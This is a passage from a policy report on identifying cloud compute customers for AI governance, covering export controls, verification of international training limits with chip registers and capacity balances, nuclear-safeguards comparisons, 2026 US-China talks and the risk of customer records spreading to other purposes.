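These figures don't show how many of the refused customers were dangerous. Banks also drop customers who bring in little profit, whatever their risk. Risk and low profit reinforce each other as reasons to refuse, because a careful check can cost more than the bank earns from a small customer.

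The same calculation would apply to compute. Suppose a provider earns 20 percent on each sale and spends $2,000 a year checking a foreign customer. A university group that spends $5,000 a year would earn the provider $1,000, half the cost of the check, so the provider would do better to turn it away. A developer that spends $175 million would earn the provider $35 million, enough to pay for a very thorough investigation. A licence check limited to frontier-scale customers should therefore cause little de-risking, but a duty to vet everyone could exclude many small customers in countries that providers consider risky. Shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries reportedly stopped after the November export rule, which suggests that suppliers, too, may drop a whole region.

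Regulators can also make it harder to drop customers without a reason. For contracts signed since April 2026, British banks generally have to give 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain why, with exceptions for suspected crime. A similar rule could protect ordinary cloud customers without blocking emergency orders.

### Developers that buy their own chips or go abroad

A developer that owns its data center has no outside provider that could refuse it compute. Building a data center takes a year or more and a lot of money, so a start-up that loses its licence would have little chance of replacing rented chips in time. The largest developers can afford to build, and strict rules on renting would give them another reason to. The British amendment partly avoids this problem because it covers every data center operator, including one that is also the developer. Governments could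 also make safety duties a condition of buying the chips, which would reach both owners and renters.

Limits on domestic data centers don't solve the problem. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress adopts safeguards, but developers could keep using existing ones. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by the campaign group ControlAI, adds that companies could build abroad and that Chinese companies would be unaffected. ControlAI wants a direct prohibition on superintelligence instead. That would cover American developers wherever they train, but it would cover foreign developers only if their own governments agreed.

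Prison sentences may be enough to make a developer with American offices and executives comply without any help from providers, but fines alone may not be. The 2024 Senate bill set a maximum of $1 million a day, a third of the daily cost of renting 50,000 H100s, and a company racing its competitors might choose to pay. It could not get around a refusal of compute by paying a fine. But developers with no people or property in the United States have the least to fear from American courts, and they can also most easily rent from a provider that isn't required to refuse them.

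## Evidence that countries keep to international limits on training

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would need evidence about data centers that the other controls. A country that kept to the limit while its rival secretly trained a larger model would fall behind without making anyone much safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may therefore cooperate only if they can check on each other. Cloud providers' records could be part of the evidence, but a government can order companies on its territory to falsify them.

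### What customer records could contribute

A government could collect from its cloud providers a list of their largest customers and parent companies, the total chip-hours at each site, and the dates of large jobs, then pass these to the other party to the agreement. For one site, it might declare that one customer ran a chatbot on 80,000 H100s from January to March and another trained a model on 20,000 in February. Inspectors could then check each claim.

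A forbidden training run is a violation whoever rented the chips, so the customer's name would often hardly matter. It becomes important when a developer spreads a run over several countries, or when the agreement sets a limit for each country. By the estimate cited earlier, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s abroad. A run on some of those chips in Malaysia would appear in Malaysia's records, and only the customer's identity and ownership would connect it to China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers could rent capacity in another country to avoid checks that depend on where the chips are. Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt the same rules for providers, partly to stop developers from moving to places with less oversight.

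Within one country, a regulator can check a developer's figures against its provider's bills because the two companies usually have different interests. This does not work if the government itself is behind the secret run, since it could make the developer, the provider and the electricity company all file matching false records. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) describes how a government could also hide a training run by forcing several firms to contribute a few chips each. An inspector who audited only one firm would see very little of the run, so Shavit suggests monitoring all the firms together, as if they were one large owner.

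### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to know how many chips a country has before they can check how those chips were used. Shavit proposes an international directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner. This is practical because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty with such a register in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility and register the chips' location, type, number and network connections. They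 would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A company with a small cluster might have to send it to a monitored data center and use it remotely, much as a cloud customer does now.

A state could still hide chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 or more H100s by their size, heat and power lines, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A site with 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days at 50 percent utilization on 8-bit numbers.

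### Checking what the chips did

Shavit's scheme would make the chips produce evidence. At random moments, built-in software would copy the part of the model in a chip's memory and store a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could later pick a chip, read its hashes and ask for the transcript of the training run that produced them. The inspector and the developer would then test the transcript by rerunning parts of the training on a small cluster that both trust, so that the inspector doesn't see the developer's secrets.

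Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Take a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and a world stock of 10 million H100s, and imagine a developer that goes to twice the limit. Copies from the first half of the run prove nothing, because the developer could have stopped there. If the second half takes 30 days, it needs about 49,000 chips by Shavit's assumptions, or 0.49 percent of the stock. About 95 percent of those chips would have saved at least one copy in that time. For a 90 percent chance of catching one of them, inspectors would need to examine:

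**log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 0.0049 × 0.95) ≈ 490 chips a month**

That is about 6,000 chips a year worldwide. If the limit were as low as the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the number would be 2.4 million.

Shavit treats the chips' owner and the developer as one party. On rented chips, the inspector would find the hash on the provider's hardware, but the customer would have the transcript, so the provider would have to record which customer used each chip and when. The scheme also has unsolved problems. Researchers have fooled earlier methods for checking transcripts, and many chips now in use lack the necessary security features.

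Later proposals rely more on equipment outside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that operators keep a registry of everything their chips do and that inspectors rerun some of the listed jobs. It also suggests dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips with only slow links between them. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. The slow links would limit training even if the operator lied about its customers. But better methods for training across slow links would weaken this safeguard, and it could obstruct lawful work with images or video.

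Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, focus on protecting secrets. Network equipment or the chips would produce codes that commit an operator to the data and programs it used, without revealing them. The operator would later bring the originals to a neutral data center that both countries had built and inspected. There, the codes would show whether the originals matched what the operator had used, and software would test whether they followed the rules. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort.

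The most direct role the UN board describes for cloud providers is to withhold large amounts of compute until a developer has notified its government or an international body of its training run, as in the lighter version of licensing described earlier. The board considers this technically feasible but adds that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Experts disagree much more about building verification into chips. Their views range from an estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to a belief that it is impossible.

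### What employees and spies could add

Staff may know about work that isn't in any record. Baker and colleagues propose that operators regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also show employees the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and ask whether those parts are accurate. A researcher who spent February training a model would notice if the declaration listed the chips used for that training as serving a chatbot.

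A government could limit this risk by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them very little. Intelligence agencies might still learn of the project in other ways, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they know. However, whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that countries will be able to evade the technical checks until much more research is done.

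The proposals use operators' records in different ways:

| Proposal | What operators or developers would record | Main independent checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shavit | Training transcripts | Chip directory and random chip inspections |
| Scher and Thiergart | Registry of chip activity | Reruns and limits on network links |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Notice before a large run, which the provider checks | Audits, hardware and whistleblowers |
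| Baker and colleagues | Declared jobs | Chip features, network taps, power sensors, staff and intelligence |
| Harack and colleagues | Codes that commit them to their data and programs | A neutral data center and intelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | Chip register and declared jobs | Resident inspectors, cameras, power readings and reruns |

### Adding up a country's computing

With a register of chips and a list of declared jobs, an inspector can draw up a capacity balance, which compares what the chips could have done with what the country reports:

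**unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in the period − verified uses − verified idle time**

Imagine a country that declares 1 million H100s. In 90 days they provide 2,160 million chip-hours, and the inspectors manage to verify the following:

| | Million chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Capacity | 2,160 |
| Running models for users | 1,100 |
| Permitted training | 500 |
| Experiments and tests | 300 |
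| Idle or under repair | 216 |
| Unexplained | 44 |

The unexplained part is only 2 percent of capacity. It could support a training run of about 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 50 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could not confirm that the country had complied, because they would have to assume the faster case, which a country that wanted to cheat would choose.

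The larger the national stock, the more computing a small percentage represents:

| Unexplained share of capacity | Hidden run, 16-bit at 40% | Hidden run, 8-bit at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 1% | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 5% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^26 |

A violator could also spread a run over four quarters, using 1 percent of its capacity in each, which would add up to 3 × 10^26 at the faster rate. Inspectors would have to carry unexplained hours forward from each quarter to the next. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, a forbidden run would take 0.013 percent of this country's capacity for a quarter. No national total will be that accurate, so enforcing a limit this low depends on the inspections and reruns at each site.

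The verified uses are uncertain too, because the chip-hours a declared job needs depend on utilization. If inspectors assume 40 percent utilization and the operator reaches 50, a declared 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP leaves 14 million chip-hours free for other work. The same difference across all 1,900 million working chip-hours in the example would free 380 million, enough for a secret 16-bit run of nearly 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

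Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume a high utilization. This closes this gap, but an honest operator that reached only 40 percent would have 14 million chip-hours it could not explain. They also suggest helping such operators run their chips more efficiently, and watching power and network patterns for signs that someone has found a faster method.

Power meters alone will not be enough to verify that a country is keeping to a limit on training. The tightest limit on hidden work in the study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham is 5.9 percent of capacity. If that limit applied to the whole country, it would leave room for 127 million hidden chip-hours, enough for about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization.

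The balance also covers only chips that appear in the register. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Even 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month at 40 percent utilization, without changing the declared total.

A cap on the number of chips a country may own would be much easier to verify than a cap on training. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would only have to count the declared chips and look for hidden ones. They wouldn't need customer records or utilization figures. But such a cap would also restrict computing for ordinary services and science.

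### How nuclear inspectors do it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material with a similar calculation. A country keeps accounts for each facility and reports them to the agency, whose inspectors count containers, weigh them and analyse samples. They then compare the results with the accounts:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

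The result is rarely exactly zero, even in an honest country. In 2003, Japan announced that after some 25 years, its Tokai plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, had about 206 kilograms less plutonium than its accounts showed. Japan then recalculated how much had gone into waste or decayed, which reduced the gap to 59 kilograms, still more than seven times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

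Large plants have the same difficulty as large computing stocks. The IAEA's standard measurement uncertainty for plutonium at this type of plant is 1 percent. Japan designed a newer plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes a year, so a 1 percent error there would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore supplements accounts with other safeguards, and Scher and colleagues cite its figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

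Shavit finds the nuclear example encouraging because the same centrifuges can produce fuel for a reactor or uranium for a bomb, and inspectors have learned to tell which one a country is making. Monitoring AI training may also take a similar number of inspectors. Shavit estimates that about 232 could detect forbidden training runs of around 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a working version of Shavit's logging scheme.

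The main difference is that inspectors can still weigh plutonium at the end of the year, but they can count chip-hours only if someone recorded them. Counting all 1 million chips in December doesn't show an inspector how they were used in June. A country that diverts plutonium also has to keep or move a dangerous metal that can leave detectable traces, while a secret training run produces a file that fits on a few disks.

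The relevant amount also changes faster for AI. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Negotiators would have to lower both the limit and the permitted measurement error regularly. Inspectors may also need access to a company's code and data, which are easier to steal than a container's weight is to misuse.

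### What China and the United States ask of their own providers

China has stricter identity rules than the United States. Since December 2022, its law against telecom and online fraud has required cloud providers to obtain customers' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who withholds them. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to keep their logs for at least six months. American providers have no such general duty, so on paper China could more easily list its large cloud customers.

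The Chinese rules serve domestic purposes, such as catching fraudsters, and don't require providers to add up how much computing each customer uses for training. Foreign officials would also struggle to get the records, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. An agreement to limit training would have to give inspectors another means of access, and they would still have to verify whatever the Chinese government let them see.

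The United States would have to build more of the system from scratch. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a training agreement would probably need a similar law, including a duty to identify American customers. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust the other's list of customers.

### Talks on pacing in late 2026

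On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on such tools. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked for an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown or propose a limit.

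A limit on training would only partly achieve that, because automated research mostly consists of running existing models, which a provider can't tell from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models did not yet seem capable enough for this to matter much, and that verification would become harder as they improved.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a new dialogue on AI safety as one of the main results of the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington had issued no matching statement when the article appeared. The presidents were due to meet again in late September, according to Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for that meeting, according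 to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both sides to discuss pacing AI development at their September dialogue.

There is no sign that countries have agreed on a limit on training since then. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argued on 6 October that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Verification cannot resolve that disagreement, because China would have little reason to sign limits that preserved an American lead, even if a perfect capacity balance would show that both countries were keeping to them.

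Researchers in the two countries have made more progress on the technical questions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses ways to turn safety commitments into statements that the other side can check, through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure itself. It calls for further research and testing with governments and industry. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that developers need not be the only ones to hold the records of what their models did, and that cryptography can prove facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data.

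## The spread of customer records to other purposes

A cloud provider's list of verified customers, compiled to help catch hackers, could also interest a tax inspector, an immigration officer or a film studio. Function creep occurs when data or powers created for one purpose come to serve others without anyone making a fresh decision. A new use that a legislature debates and approves expands the system but is not function creep. Many real cases are less clear, because the vote was rushed or the law was worded so loosely that officials could add uses later.

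### From hacking to AI

The American plan to identify cloud customers has already changed purpose once. *Executive Order 13984* (2021) targets foreign hackers. It defines malicious cyber-enabled activity as an attempt to compromise computers, networks or the information on them, and it does not mention AI.

In October 2023, President Biden's AI order added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) presented this as a further step under the national emergency over foreign hacking declared in 2015. Such an emergency gives the president broad economic powers, so Biden did not need a vote in Congress.

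The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal then stretched the idea of hacking. Its list of worrying AI capabilities included generating disinformation, which doesn't require breaking into a computer. Allison and Triolo saw the proposal as an attempt to solve three problems at once: foreign hacking, Chinese companies' evasion of chip controls, and the wider risks of advanced AI.

The rule never took effect, so no provider's records changed purpose. The export-control rule of November 2026 is also based on a different law. But the episode shows that a president can easily repurpose an identification scheme that is based on an executive order.

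### Who wanted wider uses in 2024, and who warned of them

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but considered part of the proposal illegal. CDT (2024) pointed out that the AI reports would have given Commerce names, addresses and payment details automatically, although the Stored Communications Act requires the government to have at least a subpoena to obtain them. Commerce was relying on its emergency powers, but CDT argued that the general law granting those powers could not override a specific one like the Stored Communications Act. No court has decided the question.

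CDT also objected to the wording. A provider would have had to report training that "could result" in a model with capabilities that "could be used" for malicious activity, and CDT could not think of a large model that this would clearly exclude. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*, the commerce secretary would have set the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules, and updated them as technology advanced. American agencies can usually issue such rules without public consultation.

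CDT did not consider the identification duty itself illegal, but warned that it would affect Americans too. Foreign visitors can get driver's licences, so a provider can't use one to tell whether someone is American and would probably ask for a passport or green card instead. It might then keep a copy to satisfy auditors. CDT wanted providers to destroy any copies promptly after checking the documents.

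The Global Network Initiative, which works on privacy and free expression, expected the stored data to attract both hackers and government orders (GNI, 2024). In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF shared the government's aim but warned of new privacy risks. The law firm Wiley had warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the original order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track internet users.

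Cloud companies mostly argued through their trade associations that the checks would not work. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) told Commerce that customer identification would "do little" for the security concerns behind the orders. Companies that would have had to pay for the checks had an obvious reason to argue this. But the associations also asked Commerce to move the AI reports into a separate rule so that it could consider them more thoroughly, according to SIIA (2024), the trade group that submitted the letter. Commerce would then have had to decide on the change of purpose separately.

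Copyright holders made the clearest request for a wider use. They wanted the rule to cover companies that register domain names and, ideally, to make those companies take down pirate sites, according to RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* (2024). This would not have been a large step, because the proposal's definition of cloud infrastructure already included content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, as Slack, Duffy and colleagues pointed out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

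The film industry had wanted such records for years. In 2015 its American trade association asked that services that hide domain owners' names reveal them in clear cases of abuse, without a court order or subpoena, according to TorrentFreak's *MPAA Wants to Kill Domain Name Privacy, For Some*. In Europe, 57 media and rights groups signed a letter asking the European Commission for identity checks on online businesses, according to Piracy Monitor's *European media industry proposes identity screening to EU*.

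Customer records have spread to other purposes partly through a cybersecurity law, the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022. It requires domain registries and registrars to keep accurate, verified records of domain owners and to answer lawful requests for them from "legitimate access seekers" within 72 hours. Private companies with a legal basis for asking may qualify.

American copyright holders could benefit from better cloud records without a new law. Since 1998 they have been able to use a subpoena issued by a court clerk, without a judge's approval, to make a hosting company identify a customer accused of infringement. If hosting companies verified their customers, these subpoenas would produce real names more often.

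### How bank reporting grew

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions, to help with criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. It has since grown in almost every possible direction:

| Year | Change | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | Casinos have to report | Treasury |
| 1992 | Treasury may require reports of suspicious transactions | Congress |
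| 2001 | Intelligence work against terrorism becomes a purpose, and intelligence agencies get access | Congress |
| 2013 | Virtual-currency exchanges count as money transmitters | FinCEN |
| 2021 | Antiquities dealers join the list of covered businesses | Congress |
| 2025 | Some businesses near the Mexican border must report cash transactions above $200 | FinCEN |

Congress made several of these changes openly, though it passed the 2001 law only six weeks after the September 11 attacks. FinCEN's changes are closer to mission creep. It extended coverage to virtual-currency exchanges by issuing guidance on how existing rules applied to them.

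Inflation caused one of the largest expansions, which isn't in the table because nobody decided on it. The Treasury set the threshold for cash reports at $10,000 in 1972, equivalent to about $73,000 in 2023, and has never adjusted it. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90 percent a year.

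### New uses and new companies after 2001

After the September 11 attacks, the Treasury began to demand large amounts of data from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, to trace the financing of terrorism. The data came from SWIFT's American data center. SWIFT had kept the messages to run its service and did not have to collect anything new. The Treasury used subpoenas based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the same law that later supported the cloud orders. The public learned of the program only in June 2006, from American newspapers.

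US surveillance law has expanded to cover more companies. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, intelligence agencies can make American providers hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. One company argued that it was not the kind of provider the law covered, and the surveillance courts agreed in 2022 and 2023. The New York Times later reported that the company was a data center for cloud computing.

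In April 2024 Congress extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Critics pointed out that the new wording could cover an office landlord. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the definition, but Congress did not narrow it that year.

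A company that rents out AI chips has access to equipment that stores customers' communications. If the law also required the company to verify its customers, an intelligence agency could use those records to find a foreign target's machines more easily, even though neither the verification law nor the surveillance law would have been written for that purpose.

### The Anthropic letter of June 2026

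On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. The company shut off both models for all customers that night.

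Anthropic and the government disagreed about the reason for the restriction. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

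In his letter, Lutnick relied on a law that allows controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military might use for intelligence, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), describing a copy that Bloomberg obtained. The government thus applied a power aimed at foreign military intelligence to every foreign student with a chatbot subscription. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

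It was also unclear whether the law applied to the use of chatbots from abroad. The letter covered sending or taking a model out of the United States "in any manner", but a chatbot user abroad receives answers, not the model's weights. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* assumes that Anthropic read the letter as covering such use, and doubts whether existing law supports that reading.

The bill to give BIS power over rented chips could also remove this doubt by giving the bureau clear authority over access to AI models, if Congress includes finished software services, as the House version appears to do. The law could then determine who may use a chatbot, even though it is meant to keep Chinese developers off American chips. IAPS recommends covering raw computing and managed platforms. It does not rule out including software services, because Congress could use the bill to set explicit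 limits on what BIS may control. Officials would then have less reason to rely on powers designed for something else.

The letter also gave AI companies a reason to collect more data. Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too, which suggests that it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls for assessing users' nationality.

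A provider that checks only frontier-scale customers might need files on a few dozen companies. Checking every user of an AI model could require far more, as Anthropic says Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. If it also recorded passport details, an investigator could more easily connect a stored conversation with a named person.

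### When a new use is worth having

Some additional uses would be hard to oppose. If a provider had verified its customers for export controls and one of them attacked a hospital, few people would object to the provider giving that customer's name to the police. Even critics of the 2024 rule, such as CDT and ITIF, supported its aim of stopping foreign hackers.

People may also decide to keep a use of customer records that began in secret. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an interim agreement on American access to SWIFT data, but a few months later it approved a revised one with more protections. In reviews since then, the European Commission has credited the program with producing useful leads in terrorism investigations in Europe.

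The strongest reason for caution is that new uses often require more data. A list of the 30 largest AI developers would not help a film studio looking for a pirate site that runs on one cheap server. It would rarely help the police either, since most hackers rent only a few machines. Once officials accept fighting piracy or ordinary cybercrime as a purpose, they have a reason to identify millions of small customers. A legislature that wants this should decide on it separately and name the agencies that may see the records and the legal process they must follow.

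### How safeguards have fared

A high threshold protects most customers only if someone maintains it. The $10,000 limit on cash reports lost about 86 percent of its value in half a century. A fixed compute threshold could lose its effect much faster. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $175 million at the prices used earlier. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost after a decade would be:

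**$175 million ÷ 2^5 ≈ $5.5 million**

Many universities and ordinary companies could afford that. Raising the threshold regularly would keep them out, but an agency with the power to adjust it could also lower it. In March 2025 FinCEN required money-service businesses in 30 postal codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. When it renewed the order that September, it raised the amount to $1,000, still a tenth of the usual threshold.

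Limiting the records to companies would only partly protect individuals. SWIFT's customers are financial institutions, but the messages they send contain the names and account numbers of private people. A cloud provider's file on a corporate customer would similarly include identity documents for the company's owners and the internet addresses its employees log in from. The limit would still keep students and hobbyists with their own accounts out of the system.

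Purpose limitation worked better for SWIFT after 2010 than for the American cloud orders. The US agreement with the EU allows searches only to investigate terrorism and its financing, and requires the Treasury to delete unused data after five years. Independent overseers can block a search. Neither side can change these terms alone. Europol, the EU's police agency, must check each American request for data. In 2011 its data-protection supervisors found that Europol had approved every request, even though the requests were too general to check properly.

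The 2021 cloud order gave much weaker protection. It called for rules limiting other parties' access to customer records, except where that access was consistent with the order and allowed by law. It also did not restrict authorized intelligence and police work. The next president could change the order's purpose by signing a new one.

Expiry dates rarely end a program. The national emergency over hacking, declared in 2015, lapses each year unless the president renews it, according to the White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2024). President Biden renewed it in 2024 and President Trump in 2025 (White House, 2025). Section 702 faces a harder test because Congress must vote to renew it. Congress did so in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 renewal also widened the definition of a provider. But Congress had to debate the program at each deadline, and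 in 2024 critics used that debate to win tighter rules on FBI searches.

In April 2024, a proposal to require agencies to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans' communications failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie.

A warrant rule also gives customers little protection if the government receives the records automatically. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records. Two years later Congress required legal process to obtain those records, but exempted the reports that banks must file by law. Investigators can therefore search millions of these reports without a warrant. CDT feared the same result for cloud customers.

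Another gap in the Stored Communications Act is that it restricts what providers may give the government but generally lets them share customer records, though not the contents of files, with private companies. An agency might then buy the records from a data broker. The House passed a bill to stop such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

Published statistics can show that people are using a system far more than anyone expected. In April 2022 the US government reported that the FBI had made up to 3.4 million searches of Section 702 data for information on Americans in a single year. Two years later the figure was about 57,000. Publication doesn't explain the whole drop, because the FBI had already begun to change its search system in 2021 and the government later changed its counting method. About 1.9 million of the original searches came from one investigation, a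 search for potential victims of foreign hackers. Still, the 2022 figure gave Congress and the public something specific to ask the FBI about. SWIFT's customers had no such figure before 2006, because the program was secret.

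## Which design each purpose needs, and where they conflict

A government that wants to use cloud customers' identities has to decide whom providers should identify, how large an order triggers the check, and who may see the result. A design that suits one purpose may be useless for another, so the table gives a workable design for each purpose. Few proposals specify how long providers should keep records, so the retention periods are estimates of how long officials would need the records.

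| | Export controls | Early notice | Checking reports | Tracing | Licences and safety duties | International limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is identified | Foreign-owned companies, up to the ultimate parent | All developers, by company | All developers, with subsidiaries | All customers, down to the real person | All developers, by licence holder | All developers, with parent and country |
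| Threshold | 12 million TPP | 10^26 FLOP planned | The legal threshold, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | None | The licensing threshold | The agreed limit, perhaps 10^24 FLOP |
| Timing | Before service and after any change | When the customer reserves chips | After training | After an attack | Before service and when a licence ends | Throughout |
| Detail | Owners, headquarters, number of chips | Name, chips, dates | Chip-hours, utilization, type of job | Identity, payments, logins, addresses | Licence status, planned computing | Every site's chips and jobs |
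| Retention | Five years | Until some months after release | As long as the regulator can impose a fine | About a year for logs, two for identity | The contract and any appeal | The life of the agreement |
| Recipient | Export-control agency | Agency that tests models | AI regulator | Police with a legal order | Provider receives the status list | Inspectors from other countries |
| Consequence | Licence or refusal | Preparation and tests | Questions, then fines | Criminal investigation | Refusal or cut-off | Diplomatic response |

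### Whom to identify

Export-control officials are interested only in customers from certain countries, but a provider has to check every customer above the threshold to find them, because a company registered in Delaware may have a parent in Hangzhou. For most of the other purposes, nationality hardly matters. An agency that tests new models, for example, needs notice of an American developer's training run at least as much as a foreign developer's.

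American law makes it easier to set up a scheme that covers only foreign customers. The emergency powers behind the presidential orders on cloud customers apply to dealings with foreign persons. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand some information from American companies, but Heim and colleagues think it does not provide a lasting basis for checking those companies, and they expect the government to need new legislation. A president could therefore order providers to identify foreign customers, but would probably need Congress for a scheme that serves the other purposes.

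The purposes also differ in how far up a chain of ownership the provider has to look. A regulator asking about a training run needs a company that will respond to its questions, which is usually easy to find. An export-control official needs the ultimate parent, which can take much more work to identify. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) describes this difficulty under another BIS rule, which covers companies at least half owned by firms on US restricted lists. If one listed firm owns 30 percent of a customer and a firm on a different list owns 25 percent, someone has to notice that together they own 55 percent. The law firm knew of no commercial screening tool that adds up ownership across lists. It also warned that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS requires.

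### Why one threshold cannot serve both export control and early notice

The November export rule applies to customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 of the faster H100s. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, a customer exactly at that limit would perform:

**12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second**

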